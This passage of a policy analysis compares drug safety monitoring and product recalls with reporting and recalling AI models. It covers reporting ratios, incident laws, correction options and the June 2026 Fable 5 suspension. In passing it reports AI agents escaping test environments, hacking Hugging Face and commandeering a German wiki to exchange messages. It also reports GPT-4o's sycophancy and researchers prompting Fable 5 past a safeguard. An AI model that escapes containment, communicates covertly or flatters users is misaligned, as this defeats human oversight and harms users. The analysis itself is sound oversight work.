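Regulators receive far too many reports to spot every pattern by reading them. One statistic that helps is the proportional reporting ratio, which the European Medicines Agency uses, according to *The role of antipsychotics and other drugs*. It compares how large a share of one drug's reports concern a particular reaction with the share for all other drugs. The same calculation would work for reports about AI models:

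| | Reports about a given ability | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other models | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

> Ratio = (30 / 1,000) ÷ (50 / 10,000) = 3% ÷ 0.5% = 6

A signal usually requires a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the numbers are from what we would expect if the model and the ability were unrelated. Chance alone produces a value of 4 or more a little under 5% of the time. In the example, chi-squared is about 75, so the 30 reports easily count as a signal.

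Regulators check thousands of pairs of drugs and reactions, so some unrelated pairs will pass by chance. Among 1,000 unrelated pairs, about 45 would have a chi-squared value above 4, though the other two conditions would remove some of them. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* therefore corrects for the number of comparisons.

Even a strong signal doesn't prove that the drug caused the reaction. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* treats a high ratio as a reason to investigate, because the ratio measures what people report rather than what happens to them. Suppose every model has the ability in the example, but newspapers write about it in only one model, and that model's users become six times as likely to mention it. The ratio would be about 6 even though the models don't differ. Something like this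 could have happened with o3's ability to work out where photographs were taken, since the older GPT-4o was nearly as good at it.

A real problem can also produce no signal. If users sent in 4,000 more reports complaining about the model's flattery, the 30 reports would be 0.6% of the new total and the ratio would fall to 1.2. A more serious weakness for checking a declared envelope is that the ratio compares products with each other. If every leading model became able to break into well-defended networks in the same month, the ratio for each would stay near 1, even if every developer had declared that its model couldn't.

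### How often drugs turn out to be dangerous, and how fast regulators act

New safety problems are common in approved drugs. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports that 32% had at least one later safety event. The 123 events included 61 boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind), 59 safety announcements and three withdrawals. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, according to a summary by Fricker for the cancer news site ecancer.

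Biologics (drugs made from living cells or organisms) and psychiatric drugs had more safety events than other drugs. So did drugs that the FDA approved through a faster pathway or close to its review deadline. Hurried reviews may miss more problems, but the FDA also tends to hurry drugs for serious diseases, and those drugs may be riskier anyway.

A more recent study covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved through its accelerated pathway between 2011 and 2020. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found later safety actions for 36 of them (69%), with a median of 2.2 years to the first. The 69% is not directly comparable with Downing's 32% because it includes ordinary additions to label warnings. Only two of the drugs left the market for safety reasons.

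Onakpoya and colleagues searched medical literature and regulators' records for medicines withdrawn because of side effects and found 462, nearly all withdrawn between 1953 and 2013. The median gap between the first published report of the side effect and the drug's first withdrawal in any country was six years, or three years for drugs launched after 1960.

The gap is shorter partly because of how the researchers chose the drugs. A drug launched in 2005 could appear in their list only if it was withdrawn within about eight years, so slow withdrawals of recent drugs are missing. They also found that earlier reports didn't lead to faster action. The study can't show how often regulators were right to wait, because it leaves out drugs that stayed on sale after a false alarm.

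The evidence for withdrawal was often weak. In 71% of cases the best evidence was individual case reports, with no controlled study. That share fell from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched from 2000 to 2008, though the later group had only 26 drugs. Regulators also often disagreed, since 39% of the drugs were withdrawn in just one country.

Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck launched in 1999, stayed on sale for almost four years after a large trial suggested that it might cause heart attacks. The trial, published in November 2000, compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 patients. Heart attacks affected 0.4% of the patients on Vioxx and 0.1% of those on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, and the trial couldn't rule that out because it had no placebo group. The FDA had the risk added to the label in 2002. Merck withdrew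 Vioxx in September 2004, after a second trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes with Vioxx as with a placebo. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the US.

Doctors' reports were poorly suited to finding this danger. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to blame a painkiller. Reports work better for reactions that rarely happen without the drug. Similarly, a user might well report a model that breaks into a network by itself, but hardly anyone would notice if a model made the average scam email a little more convincing.

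### How much goes unreported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) combined 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers searched intensively for side effects, for example by following patients in a hospital, and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the side effects had not been reported. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. In studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

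A 2022 review, *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, includes some examples of better reporting. At one Australian centre, staff had reported the reactions of 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs. But Canada's national programme had received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which large areas of skin die and peel off. The difference suggests that a hospital can get most serious cases reported if it makes an effort, even though national systems usually don't receive reports of most such cases.

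Doctors may fail to report adverse drug reactions because they forget, lack time, have a conflict of interest or don't know how the system works. Manufacturers have to report them, but *Why are there deadly drugs?* describes documented cases in which manufacturers disguised the nature of the reactions. An AI developer could do something similar by filing a new hacking ability under "policy violation".

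If people report 6% of cases, 30 reports represent about 500 cases. But this estimate is reliable only if the reporting rate is known, and the rate may be quite different for a new product. The proportional reporting ratio is more reliable when the rate is unknown, because under-reporting cancels out if it affects every product and every kind of report equally. The ratio is distorted when people are more willing to report some things than others.

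### What AI developers have to report

The EU and California both require developers to report serious incidents involving advanced AI models. The EU has a separate rule for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (the most advanced general-purpose models) | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | "Without undue delay" | In force since August 2025 |
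| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 if someone may have died; 2 for widespread infringements | Little practical effect until at least December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 (the most advanced models) | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |

Latham & Watkins, a law firm, reported the deadlines for high-risk systems, and the National Law Review reported those for California. The EU has postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 applies to little yet. The Commission had also not published its final guidance on the article when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reviewed the changes in 2026.

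The EU's template for reports about general-purpose models makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Drug regulators learned to offer similar reassurance because people who fear blame tend not to report problems. OpenAI has filed at least one EU report, about a disused German wiki that its agents took over to exchange messages. The Commission confirmed the filing but wouldn't give its date, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported promptly (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*).

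None of these rules makes exceeding a declared capability reportable by itself. Both EU articles cover incidents with serious consequences, such as a death or disruption of critical infrastructure. California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that laws in New York and Illinois use the same definition.

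California's definition had an early test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that agents in an internal evaluation had escaped onto the internet and hacked another company, Hugging Face. A state official told lawmakers in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the same incident was reportable in Europe, though similar ones in future may not be.

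Arnold and Llerena want developers to report unexpected results, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures before anyone is hurt. Because such reports would be more frequent, they suggest that most could be brief or periodic, and that companies could sometimes combine them anonymously. Under such a rule, a developer that declared a limit of 5% on a family of hacking tasks and then found its model completing 12% would have to tell the government, even if no criminal had discovered the model's ability.

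California also accepts confidential reports from the public through a portal run by the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which publishes the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

Journalists and researchers can't obtain the reports through public records requests, according to CalMatters (2025), and the office's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027. The FDA, by contrast, publishes data from its reports, and outside researchers search the data for safety signals. *Osilodrostat Safety Profile*, for example, uses the data to study a hormone drug.

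### Incident databases and proposals for AI

Several organisations voluntarily collect records of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and the OECD's monitor gathers news stories from around the world. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) found that the entries are mostly news events and often concern how somebody used a system. One entry is about New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software. Counting such stories shows what journalists cover, but it can't show that one version of a model has an ability that others lack.

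Dai and colleagues propose something closer to the US system for vaccines. Anyone affected by a particular AI system could report a bad experience, and an administrator would combine the reports, look for patterns and act on them. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. The researchers knew of no such system in mainstream use for AI.

The main example is the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic in April 2025. Users complained on social media that the model was endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. That was quick, but the problem affected nearly everyone and produced funny screenshots. A fault that affected only people asking about one rare disease would probably have attracted much less attention.

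*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also recommended reporting by developers and users, citing the reporting systems for medicines. Progress has been slow even for AI products that the FDA already regulates. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for monitoring after release.

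*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) adapts drug monitoring in two ways. It compares users with others in the same group, because long sessions might be healthy for adults but a sign of dependency in teenagers. It also escalates reports by severity rather than by number, so one very serious incident can trigger action when hundreds of minor ones would not. Severity is the better guide for dangerous capabilities, since a regulator shouldn't wait for repeated reports of a model attacking a power grid before acting.

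### Where models differ from medicines

A model's abilities depend on its tools, whereas a drug's chemistry is the same in every pharmacy. Drug regulators have some experience with a similar problem, though, because medicines interact. Reports in the FDA's database distinguish the drug mainly suspected of causing the reaction from drugs that may have interacted with it and drugs the patient was merely taking at the time. Reports about models could similarly record the scaffold a model was used with.

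Suppose 300 of the 1,000 reports in the earlier example come from people using a new scaffold, and they include 27 of the 30 reports about the ability:

| How people used the model | Reports about the ability | All reports | Share | Ratio to other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the new scaffold | 27 | 300 | 9% | 18 |
| In any other way | 3 | 700 | 0.4% | 0.9 |

The signal comes almost entirely from the combination. A developer that saw only the overall ratio of 6 might repeat its old tests in its old scaffold, find nothing and dismiss the reports. A useful reporting form would therefore ask for the model's version, the scaffold, the tools, the number of attempts, the cost and evidence that the model succeeded. Users may complain first to a company that built an app on the model, so that company would need a way to pass the complaint on.

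In other respects, AI developers have an easier job than drug regulators. A doctor can rarely give a patient the same drug again to see whether the liver fails a second time, but a developer can rerun a task the same day, so one detailed report is enough to justify a rerun. If the result repeats, a test on 100 new tasks could take days, so AI regulators have no technical reason to wait the three to six years that were typical for drugs. The provider of a hosted model can also divide the number of reports by the number of sessions it has served, whereas drug regulators often have to estimate how many people took a medicine.

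The hardest difference to overcome is that a patient with a damaged liver wants the doctor to find the cause, while a criminal who discovers a dangerous ability in a model wants to keep it secret. Serious drug reactions are, if anything, somewhat better reported than minor ones, but the most dangerous uses of AI may be the least reported. Ratios calculated from user reports could therefore make a model look safest in the area where criminals find it most useful.

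Drugs that people take for pleasure are a partial precedent. Onakpoya and colleagues counted 52 market withdrawals linked to abuse and dependence, where many users presumably liked the effect. Doctors who treat addiction can report such drugs even if the people taking them don't. For AI, the equivalent reports would come from security firms, banks' fraud teams and hospitals, which see the damage from an attack. They often won't know which model the attacker used, if any, so a coordinator would have to send details of the attack to several developers and ask each to search its records.

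## How recalls are carried out, for products and for models

In the US, companies fix or take back only about 60% to 65% of the cars and consumer goods they recall. The provider of a hosted AI model can withdraw it from every customer at once by switching it off, but nobody can take back an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. EU law allows the European Commission to ask a developer to recall a model, but not solely because the model exceeds its declared capabilities.

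### Who starts a recall

Companies start most recalls themselves. According to the FDA's *Recalls Background and Definitions*, a firm may recall a product on its own initiative, at the agency's request or under an order. The FDA can order a recall if the maker of a dangerous medical device refuses to act, but NSF, an organisation that tests and certifies products, says this is rare. Williams (2018), in *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report*, describes the vast majority of US consumer-product recalls as voluntary too. Some of these companies probably recall their products because they expect an order if they don't.

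The FDA sorts recalls by how much harm the product is likely to do:

| Category | Likely harm |
|---|---|
| Class I | A reasonable probability of serious harm to health or death |
| Class II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm |
| Class III | Harm is unlikely |
| Market withdrawal | A violation too minor for the FDA to take legal action |

The last category has a confusing name, since a withdrawal under the EU's AI Act can be a response to a grave danger.

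The FDA first decides whether a product violates its rules, then classifies the recall by how dangerous the violation is. An AI regulator could do the same, asking only for a corrected declaration in the lowest class and reserving the highest for abilities such as breaking into hospital computers.

### The duty to report a danger

Companies that make or sell consumer goods in the US must notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning that a product has a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury. A company that isn't sure whether it has to report may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. After that, the commission presumes the company knows whatever a diligent investigation would have revealed.

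The commission's reporting rule applies even if nobody has been hurt, whereas California's rule for AI incidents mostly requires actual harm. The commission also keeps most reports confidential, and many lead to no action, which should make companies less afraid to file. A similar rule could work for AI developers, since ten working days would be enough to check a suspicious result if the developer had fresh tasks ready.

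The statute behind this duty, published by GovInfo, also covers products that fail to meet a voluntary safety standard on which the commission has relied. This is a useful precedent for declarations because it gives legal force to a standard that began as voluntary. A legislature could require developers to report any model that exceeds a declaration on which a regulator has relied. But the consumer standards apply to a whole type of product, whereas a declaration is one company's prediction about one model.

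### How many recalled products get fixed

When a carmaker recalls a model in the US, it has to offer a free remedy and write to owners within 60 days of reporting the defect. It then sends the government progress reports for five years. NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) uses these reports to calculate the share of recalled cars that manufacturers have repaired, leaving out cars that owners have exported or scrapped and those that thieves have stolen. For recalls by major manufacturers from 2018 to 2022, the share was 62.1% after five quarters. It depended heavily on the age of the cars:

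| Age of the oldest car in the recall | Share repaired |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 years | 84.1% |
| 4 to 9 years | 62.6% |
| 10 years or more | 34.2% |

Owners of new cars often visit a dealer for servicing and warranty repairs, and the dealer usually knows how to contact them. Older cars change hands and go to independent garages. Repair rates also fall when remedies are delayed. Manufacturers repaired roughly 67% of cars when owners learned within 60 days that a remedy was available, and about 45% when the remedy took more than a year.

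The worst results came from the recalls of Takata airbags, which covered cars up to 20 years old and ran into a shortage of parts. Mercedes-Benz repaired 12.2% of the cars covered by those recalls and 70.2% of the cars covered by its other recalls. NHTSA can't verify the numbers manufacturers send. It also doesn't rank recalls by severity, so the averages combine recalls for misprinted labels with recalls for airbags that can kill.

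Williams reports an overall correction rate of 65% across 865 consumer product cases that the CPSC closed in fiscal years 2014 to 2016. The rate for products already in people's homes was probably lower, because the figure includes goods that manufacturers and shops still had, which are much easier to find. Recalls worked best when companies could contact buyers directly.

The correction rate is also the commission's only measure of whether a recall worked, according to the congressional watchdog GAO. It can understate a recall's success, since parents may throw away a recalled toy without telling anyone. It also depends on companies' reports, and only 61% of companies filed their monthly progress reports more than three-quarters of the time.

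Recalls reach far more of the affected products when the fix is a software update. Tesla's update to Autopilot reached nearly 99% of the recalled cars. NHTSA still requires a formal recall for these fixes. A spokesperson told Teslarati that the requirement covers any repair, "including a software update", that remedies an unreasonable safety risk, because owners need to know if the download fails or the fix doesn't work. AI developers have no equivalent general duty in the US. If a developer discovers that its model is dangerously good at hacking and tightens the classifiers without telling anyone, customers may never learn there was a problem.

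### Recalls of medical devices that use AI

The closest thing to a track record for AI recalls comes from medicine. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, compared a list of 950 devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices, or 6.3%. Some devices had several recalls, so the total was 182. The manufacturers gave these main causes:

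| Cause | Recalls | Units affected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis or measurement | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 |

Most of these devices did their declared jobs badly. None of the four causes involved a device that was dangerous because it could do more than its maker had declared.

The recalls tended to come early, with 43% in the first year after clearance. That is about twice the rate for all devices that reached the market through the same FDA route, which doesn't require new tests on patients. Many AI devices were too new to have had a late recall, so Lee and colleagues also made an estimate that allows for this. By that estimate, 3.4% of devices have their first recall within a year, another 3.1% in the next two years and another 1.7% in the two years after that. At the end of the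 study, 108 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years.

Devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon. Another possible explanation is that public companies sell more units, which gives doctors more chances to notice a fault.

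The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers. A later study found a weaker link between validation and recalls. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices and found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had a recall rate 39% higher than those with published studies. But the 95% interval ran from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high, so the data are compatible with no difference. Better testing before release plausibly prevents recalls of AI devices, but these two studies don't establish that it does.

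Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that manufacturers hadn't labelled as recalls. A similar study of language models would miss most corrections, because developers usually make them through updates that they don't label as recalls.

### Five ways to correct a released model

A developer that finds a dangerous ability can often do something less drastic than a full recall. O'Brien and colleagues divide deployment corrections into shutdown and four kinds of limits: on who can use the model, how often they can use it, which features it has, and what it can be used for. A developer might declare that its model will complete fewer than 5% of a family of hacking tasks, and an outsider might then get it to complete 12% by using a new scaffold with internet access.

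The developer could limit who uses the model, either by blocking suspicious accounts or by serving only customers it has approved, such as security firms. The model would exceed its declaration by just as much, but fewer people could use the extra capabilities. Criminals might still open new accounts or steal an approved customer's password.

A frequency limit caps the number of requests or answers per hour. If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, cutting an attacker from fifty attempts a day to ten would lower the daily chance of at least one success from 64% to 18%. The attacker can respond by waiting or using more accounts. O'Brien and colleagues recommend frequency limits for harms that depend on volume, such as mass-produced misinformation.

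Limits on features include filtering the model's answers and reducing the amount of text it can consider at once. In this example, the developer could also disconnect the model from the internet. The success rate might then fall below 5% again, if the increase depended on the connection. Removing a feature is one of the few partial corrections that could make the original declaration true, because the declaration applies to stated tools. But honest customers who need the internet connection would lose it too.

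The developer could instead forbid a use, such as testing the security of other companies' networks. Honest customers would mostly obey. To stop the others, the developer would need classifiers that recognise the forbidden use, and attackers would try to get past them.

A shutdown takes the model off the market altogether, and in the extreme case the developer destroys it. Destroying the last copy early on would usually be a mistake, because investigators need the model to reproduce the result and to check whether other models have the same ability.

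Having so many options is meant to make developers less reluctant to act. A company that can only do nothing or cut off all its customers will probably wait for very strong evidence before cutting them off while its competitors keep selling. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to decide in advance who can order each restriction, and to state in customers' contracts that restrictions are possible. In their hypothetical case, in which AI agents destabilise a small country, the head of the company's security team takes the matter to a senior executive, and they follow a plan written for such cases. The company then notifies the US cybersecurity agency and other developers, and helps customers with safety-critical services find alternatives.

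### OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI's reversal of a sycophantic GPT-4o update is an example of a voluntary correction. The company released the update on 25 April 2025 and began restoring an earlier version on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, reinforce their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive actions.

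The next day Sam Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and would follow for paid users, hopefully within hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reports 500 million active users. OpenAI therefore took three days to decide and about one more to change the model for most of its customers.

The fault was obvious to ordinary users, and OpenAI had an earlier version without it. A developer whose model exceeds its declared capabilities may have neither advantage. If an outsider's scaffold reveals a hacking ability, the earlier version may have it too, so the developer would have to test that version with the new scaffold before restoring it. If every recent version has the ability, the developer has to restrict the model or shut it down.

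The reversal also dealt with a tendency rather than a capability. GPT-4o could presumably still flatter people if they asked it to.

### Hosted and open-weight models

The provider of a hosted model can disable it within hours, as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under a US export-control order showed. This works only if the provider controls every copy. Some providers also let cloud companies or other partners run their models, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend taking special care over who can access the parameters.

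The developer of an open-weight model can remove the download page and ask other websites and cloud companies to stop offering the model. Suppose a million people have downloaded it and 99% of them delete it, matching the success of Tesla's update. Ten thousand people would still have the model, and any of them could copy it again. An unrepaired car mainly endangers the people in it and near it, but a single remaining copy of a model could make the dangerous ability available worldwide again.

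The developer also can't rely on safeguards inside the model. Ansari concludes that further training can remove them, although controls outside the model can survive if it runs on somebody else's platform. Ansari cites proposals for cloud companies to check who their customers are, as banks do. The companies could then refuse to run a recalled model for a suspicious customer, but these checks wouldn't affect models small enough to run on a home computer.

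Researchers are also trying to build models that resist harmful modification, which Reuel and colleagues list as an open problem. Even if they succeed, developers would have to build in that resistance before release. A developer planning to publish a model's parameters will have no reliable way to correct a mistake, so it needs stronger evidence and a wider safety margin than one that will host the model.

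### What remains after a shutdown

Customers build products and routines around a model, and a sudden shutdown can break them. An insurer might have written hundreds of instructions for sorting claims, tested them on one model and reassigned the staff who used to do the work. Providers normally give customers some warning before retiring a model. Facchini found that promised notice periods ranged from zero to six months, and that providers had missed them in both cases the study could check.

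An emergency recall can't wait six months, so customers need a replacement they have already tested. An older or newer model from the same provider is the obvious choice, but it may share the problem. In Facchini's experiments, the successors of retired models had the same bias towards founders from elite universities, though its strength varied. Models may also share dangerous abilities. For example, both o3 and GPT-4o could work out where a photograph was taken.

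Some customers may be unable to switch in time. In O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical case, the company exempts emergency services. This prevents immediate harm, but criminals could still reach the dangerous capability through the exempt accounts. The developer could reduce that risk by giving these customers only the features they need.

The recalled model's abilities may also survive in other models. The provider can switch off versions that customers have retrained on its servers. But someone may have trained a separate model on the recalled model's answers, as Stanford researchers did when they imitated ChatGPT using text from an OpenAI model. A model trained this way works without the original, and its owner may not know about the recall or may ignore it.

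The recalled model's work also remains available after the shutdown. If the model had found 500 security flaws, anyone with a list of them could still use it. As part of the recall, the developer would therefore have to warn the companies whose software has the flaws, and may need to use the suspended model to find the flaws again.

*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that organisations should plan for what withdrawn systems can leave behind, including distorted records, staff who have lost the skills to do the work, and victims who have no one to complain to. The paper's best-documented example is an algorithm that Dutch tax officials used from 2013 to 2019 to look for childcare benefit fraud. It treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. A parliamentary inquiry found that officials had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and the government resigned in January 2021. Reports that year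 showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

Most of that harm came from decisions officials made while the algorithm was running, so the case is weaker evidence about the effects of withdrawal. Frimpong's other example is a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned because it was biased against women, but no public evidence shows how the tool affected hiring after that. The practical advice is still sensible, and includes keeping a record of the decisions a system influenced and naming someone to correct them. For a recalled language model, that might mean checking software it wrote for a power company in the weeks before the shutdown.

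### Legal powers over AI models

Several rules could lead to action against a model that exceeds its declared capabilities, but each requires something more than the exceedance:

| Rule | What leads to action | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | A breach of the provider's duties, or serious concern about systemic risk | Compliance measures, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
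| EU Code of Practice, Measure 4.2 | The developer can no longer judge the risks acceptable | Stronger safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| US standards institute NIST's voluntary guidance | Performance or outcomes inconsistent with intended use | Replacing or deactivating the system |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defective product causes certain kinds of harm | Compensation |

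Under Article 93 of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*), the Commission may ask a provider to meet its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may ask for measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk across the EU. A recall request has to meet only the article's general condition that it be "necessary and appropriate".

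A wrong declaration might still lead the Commission to evaluate the model, and the evaluation might reveal a serious risk. The developer might also breach the Act by leaving out-of-date claims in its technical documentation, though the natural remedy would be to correct the documentation.

According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Commission can first demand documents, then test the model with help from independent experts, and then ask for measures. Although this last step is worded as a "request", a provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

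Before asking for measures, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. In the hacking example, the developer might offer to disconnect its model from the internet and pay for independent tests every month, and the Commission could accept that instead of asking for a recall. Many cases will probably end this way, because both sides avoid a long dispute and customers keep most of the product.

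The Commission doesn't appear to have used these new powers to recall a model. Christoph compares the powers with the EU's law on large online platforms, under which the Commission opened its first cases within months but imposed no fines in the first year. The team that oversees the most advanced AI models is also small. If a model suddenly became able to attack power stations, the Commission would have to act much faster than it did against those platforms, or persuade the developer to act voluntarily.

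Measure 4.2 of the Code of Practice leaves the decision to the developers who have signed it. If they can't judge a model's systemic risks acceptable, or expect that they soon won't be able to, they have to act and then reassess the risks. A developer whose model exceeded a declared ceiling could therefore strengthen its classifiers, conclude that the risk was acceptable and keep selling the model. Meta is the most prominent developer that hasn't signed the code.

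Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The reported concern is therefore how the companies contain models during tests, rather than whether released models match their declarations. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over such testing because of the Act's research exemption.

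NIST's guidance on deactivating AI systems is the closest in wording to the declare-and-recall scheme. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) treats deactivation as a high-priority step for developers of general-purpose models. But the guidance is voluntary and is based on intended use, which a model can still serve while exceeding its declared capabilities.

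The new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products, but it doesn't authorise recalls. It applies to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026, including software and AI systems. Claims can cover death, injury, and damage to private property or data. A company that loses money when criminals use a model to hack its servers mostly can't claim, because the directive excludes property and data used for professional purposes.

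When courts decide whether a product was defective, they have to consider its ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. That clearly covers a model that changes as it learns from its users. It is less clear whether a model "acquires" a feature when a customer puts it in a better scaffold without changing its parameters. But courts also have to consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people use with the product, and developers can foresee new scaffolds. An injured person could use the declaration as evidence of how safe the public was entitled to expect the model to be.

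Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they put the product on the market. They lose that defence if they control the product's software updates and the defect comes from an update or from the lack of a safety update. The provider of a hosted model controls updates for as long as the model is on sale, so it would struggle to argue that it wasn't responsible for a dangerous ability discovered in June because it had released the model in March.

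Courts may also consider a recall, although a recall doesn't by itself create a presumption that the product was defective. A developer's lawyers might therefore advise against a voluntary recall. That advice would be risky if the developer already knew about the danger, because anyone hurt afterwards could point out that the developer could have switched the model off.

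## The suspension of Fable 5 and the choice of a threshold for recall

In June 2026 the US government forced a widely used AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, off the market for the first time. It acted because outsiders had found a way past one of the model's safeguards, not because the model had exceeded its declared capabilities. But the government and Anthropic disagreed mainly about how dangerous a problem must be to justify a recall, and any declare-and-recall scheme has to settle that too.

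### From release to return

On 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and that they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. At least five other companies called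 officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of the next day conflict. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, without explaining the threat.

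At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either version, including those living in the US and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both versions off for everyone.

On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for an approved list of organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, which was reasonable because the government knew who would be using it. Commerce lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

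Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Tom's Hardware points out that Fable 5 can still identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. The model whose return the government approved therefore had the same capabilities as the one it had stopped.

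### The government's reasons and its legal tool

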